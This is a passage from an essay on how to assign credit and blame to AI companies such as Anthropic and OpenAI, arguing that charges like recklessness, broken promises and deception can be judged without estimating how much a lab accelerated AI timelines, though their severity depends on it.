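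The discount applies to credit as well. If nobody can say whether earlier AI is worse, Anthropic earns no credit for the effects of withholding Claude in 2022, and the US government earns none for any delay its chip controls caused. People can still praise a lab for its motives and its sacrifice when it gives up revenue for safety, but they should then be equally willing to blame a lab for carelessness that happened to do no harm.

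### Blame without an estimate

Some charges against a lab, such as recklessness, can be judged without knowing how far it shifted AI timelines. Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason, so a critic would have to show what the company believed and why it went ahead, but not how many weeks it cut from the timeline. OpenAI knew of the danger before it released GPT-4, which makes the charge possible, but the six months it had already spent on safety work count against the charge.

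A broken promise wrongs the people who relied on it, whether or not breaking it shifts AI timelines. If Anthropic assured Dustin Moskovitz that it would not push the frontier forward, and then pushed it forward with Claude 3, it wronged him even if OpenAI never changed its schedule. The same goes for employees who joined because they took the pledge to pause as unconditional. Both disputes are about what the company said and how people could reasonably have understood it.

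Deception is similar. If a founder tells investors that no one else could build the product, and tells regulators that someone else certainly would, the founder has misled at least one of the two groups.

These charges can establish that a company behaved badly, but how badly depends partly on the consequences. Breaking a promise is worse if it takes three months of preparation time from everyone than if it takes none, so judging how serious the breach was requires an estimate of how much it sped up AI development.
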